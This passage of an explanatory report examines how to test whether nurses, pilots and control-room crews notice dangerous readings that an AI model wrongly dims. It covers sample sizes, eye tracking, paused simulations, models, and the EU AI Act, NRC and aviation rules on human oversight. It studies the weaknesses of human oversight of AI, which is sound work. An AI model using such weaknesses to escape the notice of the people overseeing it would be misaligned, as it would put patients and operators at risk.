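That problem is worst for surprises. Once a nurse has found one dangerous reading that the assistant dimmed, the nurse will look for another, much as pilots in the flight simulator studies noticed later unexpected events more often than first ones. A different kind of event may not surprise the nurse either, because the nurse now knows that the experimenters plant problems. Each person can therefore be surprised only once, so a test of surprise needs many people.

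Even if everyone in a small test group notices the surprise event, the true miss rate could still be several percent. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that 60 nurses all notice their first surprise event is (1 − p)⁶⁰. At a miss rate of 5%, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A test of 60 nurses with no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 5%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people tested, an approximation called the rule of three. To lower the limit to 1%, about 300 nurses would all have to notice their first surprise event.

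Comparing two displays also takes large groups. The table gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference (80% power) at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

| Miss rate with one display | Miss rate with the other | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 5% | 10% | About 435 |

A test of all three versions would need about 240 nurses to detect a doubling from 20% to 40%. With 20 nurses in each group, it would detect that doubling only about a quarter of the time. A small study that finds "no significant difference" in responses to a surprise is therefore poor evidence that a design is safe.

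Testing events that operators expect takes far fewer people, because each person can respond to many events. Ten responses from one nurse provide less information than single responses from ten nurses, since a vigilant nurse will tend to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.1, dividing the total number of responses by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 gives the equivalent number of independent responses. Thirty nurses with ten events each would then provide about as much information as 158 nurses with one event each, nearly enough for two groups of 80.

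The same recruits can take both tests if the surprise comes first. Each nurse does a period of ordinary work, meets a single surprise event, and then begins a series of repeated events. Nurses must not tell colleagues who have yet to take part about the surprise. Hospitals and airlines could run the surprise event during simulator training that staff attend anyway, which would make it easier to reach 80 people per group. Students are easier to recruit than nurses, but they lack nurses' expectations about what is likely to go wrong.

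### Eye tracking, paused simulations and models

Suppose nurses take 40 seconds longer to act when the assistant has dimmed the pressure reading. An eye tracker can show whether they also took 40 seconds longer to look at it, in which case a more prominent position might help. If they looked just as soon as with the undimmed reading, the delay came after the first look. The tracker can't show whether they failed to take in the number or misjudged it.

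Testers can also pause the simulation, blank the screen and ask questions such as "Which patient's blood pressure has changed?" The best-known version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The answers can show that a nurse knows about the fall in pressure but has not yet acted on it. They do not show when the nurse found out, but testers can estimate the typical noticing time by pausing at different times for different nurses. If 30% know about the fall after 20 seconds and 60% after 40, the typical noticing time is between 20 and 40 seconds.

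The questions also have drawbacks. A question about patient 4's blood pressure suggests that it matters, so the nurse will watch it from then on. A surprise test can therefore include only one pause, after the surprise event. Some nurses will guess correctly, as a quarter would if they chose at random among four patients. Others may forget a number that they saw and used, or one that they would have checked again before acting.

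Computational models such as N-SEEV can compare dozens of layouts before researchers recruit any participants. They can also show where on a display dimming would delay people most, so that researchers can test those places. But N-SEEV treats looking at something as noticing it, and it underestimated how much more often pilots missed a first unexpected event than later ones. A favorable prediction from such a model is therefore a good reason to test a design, but it isn't evidence that operators will notice an unexpected event in time.

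### What the rules require

A rule can require that information be available, that it be easy to notice, or that someone show that operators actually notice it in time. The main rules for hospitals, control rooms and cockpits mostly do not require the third.

| Rule | Available? | Noticeable? | Shown to be noticed in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, for information about the AI system | No | No |
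| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, as far as oversight needs it | In general terms, for faults in the AI system | Not expressly |
| US nuclear alarm guidance | Yes, including suppressed alarms | Yes | Not in the alarm guidelines, but a separate validation with crews could show it |
| Flight crew alerting rule | Yes | Yes, explicitly | Applicants must show compliance, but the rule sets no noticing time or miss rate |

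#### The EU AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A high-risk assistant in an electricity control room would probably have to comply by December 2027, and one inside a medical device by August 2028.

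Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The provider must also supply clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight. A hospital might learn from these instructions that the assistant wrongly dims 2% of dangerous readings. This would help the hospital decide whether to buy the assistant, but it would not help a nurse find a reading that the assistant has just dimmed.

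Article 14 is more relevant to the nurse's problem. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to monitor the system, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

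These duties concern oversight of the AI system, but the nurse is mainly watching patients. If the assistant wrongly dims a blood pressure reading, that is a fault in the assistant, so Article 14 arguably covers it. But the nurse can't recognise the fault or override the dimming without first noticing the reading. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since many of the students in Manzey and colleagues' study followed a wrong diagnosis despite a similar warning.

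Article 14 sets no limit on noticing time or miss rate and does not expressly require an experiment with operators. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance, but does not list noticing time among them. Much therefore depends on what regulators accept as proof that people can oversee a system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, considers options from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the nurse's monitor has a button to turn off dimming, but only an experiment could show how many nurses notice the dimmed pressure in time.

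The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body, has outlined a technical standard for testing people and AI systems together, which could eventually provide some of the detail. Its *Proposed Standard* would cover an AI system's effects on human performance, thinking and perception, so the comparison of correct, wrong and absent emphasis would fit within its scope.

#### American guidance on nuclear alarms

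The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the design of control rooms, including their alarms. *Advanced Alarm Systems* (Brown, O'Hara and Higgins, 2000) revised the guidelines for these reviews, partly in response to the study of six Finnish crews. The revisions were to go into NUREG-0700, the NRC's general guide to reviewing the screens and controls that operators use.

The guidelines cover both availability and noticeability, including how a control room should code alarms and display high-priority ones, and how operators silence and acknowledge them. The full report, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Alarm Systems*, also concludes that recent research has strengthened the case for giving operators access to suppressed alarms. It adds that operators need to know how reliable an alarm is and be able to confirm that it is valid.

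Brown and colleagues listed an open issue wherever the evidence was too weak to support a guideline. One was how to design alarms that help operators detect a second event. Patient 4's falling pressure is such an event, because it begins while the nurse is already dealing with patient 2.

A reviewer can check most such guidelines by inspecting the design, without measuring how soon anyone notices an alarm. Another NRC guide, NUREG-0711, describes how to validate a complete control room by having crews work through scenarios in a simulator. Such a trial could show whether crews notice a wrongly demoted alarm, if a scenario includes one. But if ten crews took part and none missed the alarm, the result would still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 26%.

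#### Flight crew alerting and AI in aviation

American and European certification rules for large aeroplanes contain the clearest requirement that operators be able to notice an alert. Under section 25.1322 of both, flight crew alerts must be "readily and easily detectable" in all foreseeable operating conditions, including when several alerts occur together. Warnings require an immediate response, while cautions require immediate awareness and a later response. Both must attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. If the altitude alert on Flight 401 had counted as a caution under this rule, the half-second chime would not have been enough by itself.

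The rule covers alerts, so it doesn't protect an ordinary reading that an assistant has dimmed. Section 25.1302 is broader. It requires information for the crew to be accessible and usable in a way that suits the urgency of the task, and the manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely do their work with the equipment. That could lead to simulator trials with pilots, but the section sets no minimum number of pilots and no limit on how many may miss an event.

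Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act reach aircraft indirectly. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in rules for particular sectors. Article 108 does this for aviation. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, meant to support AI in the areas of aviation that Article 108 covers and later in others. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent AI work did not include a second proposal.

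That list comes from a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, in which EASA (2026) explained its approach. EASA places assistants that support a person's perception, analysis or decisions at Level 1 of its scale, below systems that act automatically. It accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions, how the design handles alerts, and whether tests covered unusual cases. A test with wrong emphasis would help answer those questions, but the paper sets no limits on how long people may take to notice something or how often they may miss it.

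EASA also suggests that some AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Such checking would be difficult for a tool that ranks information. Someone who checks only the top ten items would miss an urgent one ranked fortieth, and checking every item would use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

In June 2026, EASA also published a draft third edition of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA, the draft extends its guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, describes a form of remote oversight in which a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. That person would not be routinely scanning for problems, so if they missed an alert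 or the system failed to give one, nobody would be handling the problem.

According to the same post, the draft would also let developers collect evidence through "shadow operations". If operators did not see the assistant's output, developers could learn how often it would have played down something important, but not how often operators would have missed it as a result. A simulator test could measure that. Suppose the assistant would wrongly dim one critical event in 50 during shadow operations, and dimming raises the miss rate for such events from 20% to 40% in the simulator. Wrong dimming would then cause one additional miss in every 250 critical events, which the designer could compare with the number of misses that correct highlighting prevents.
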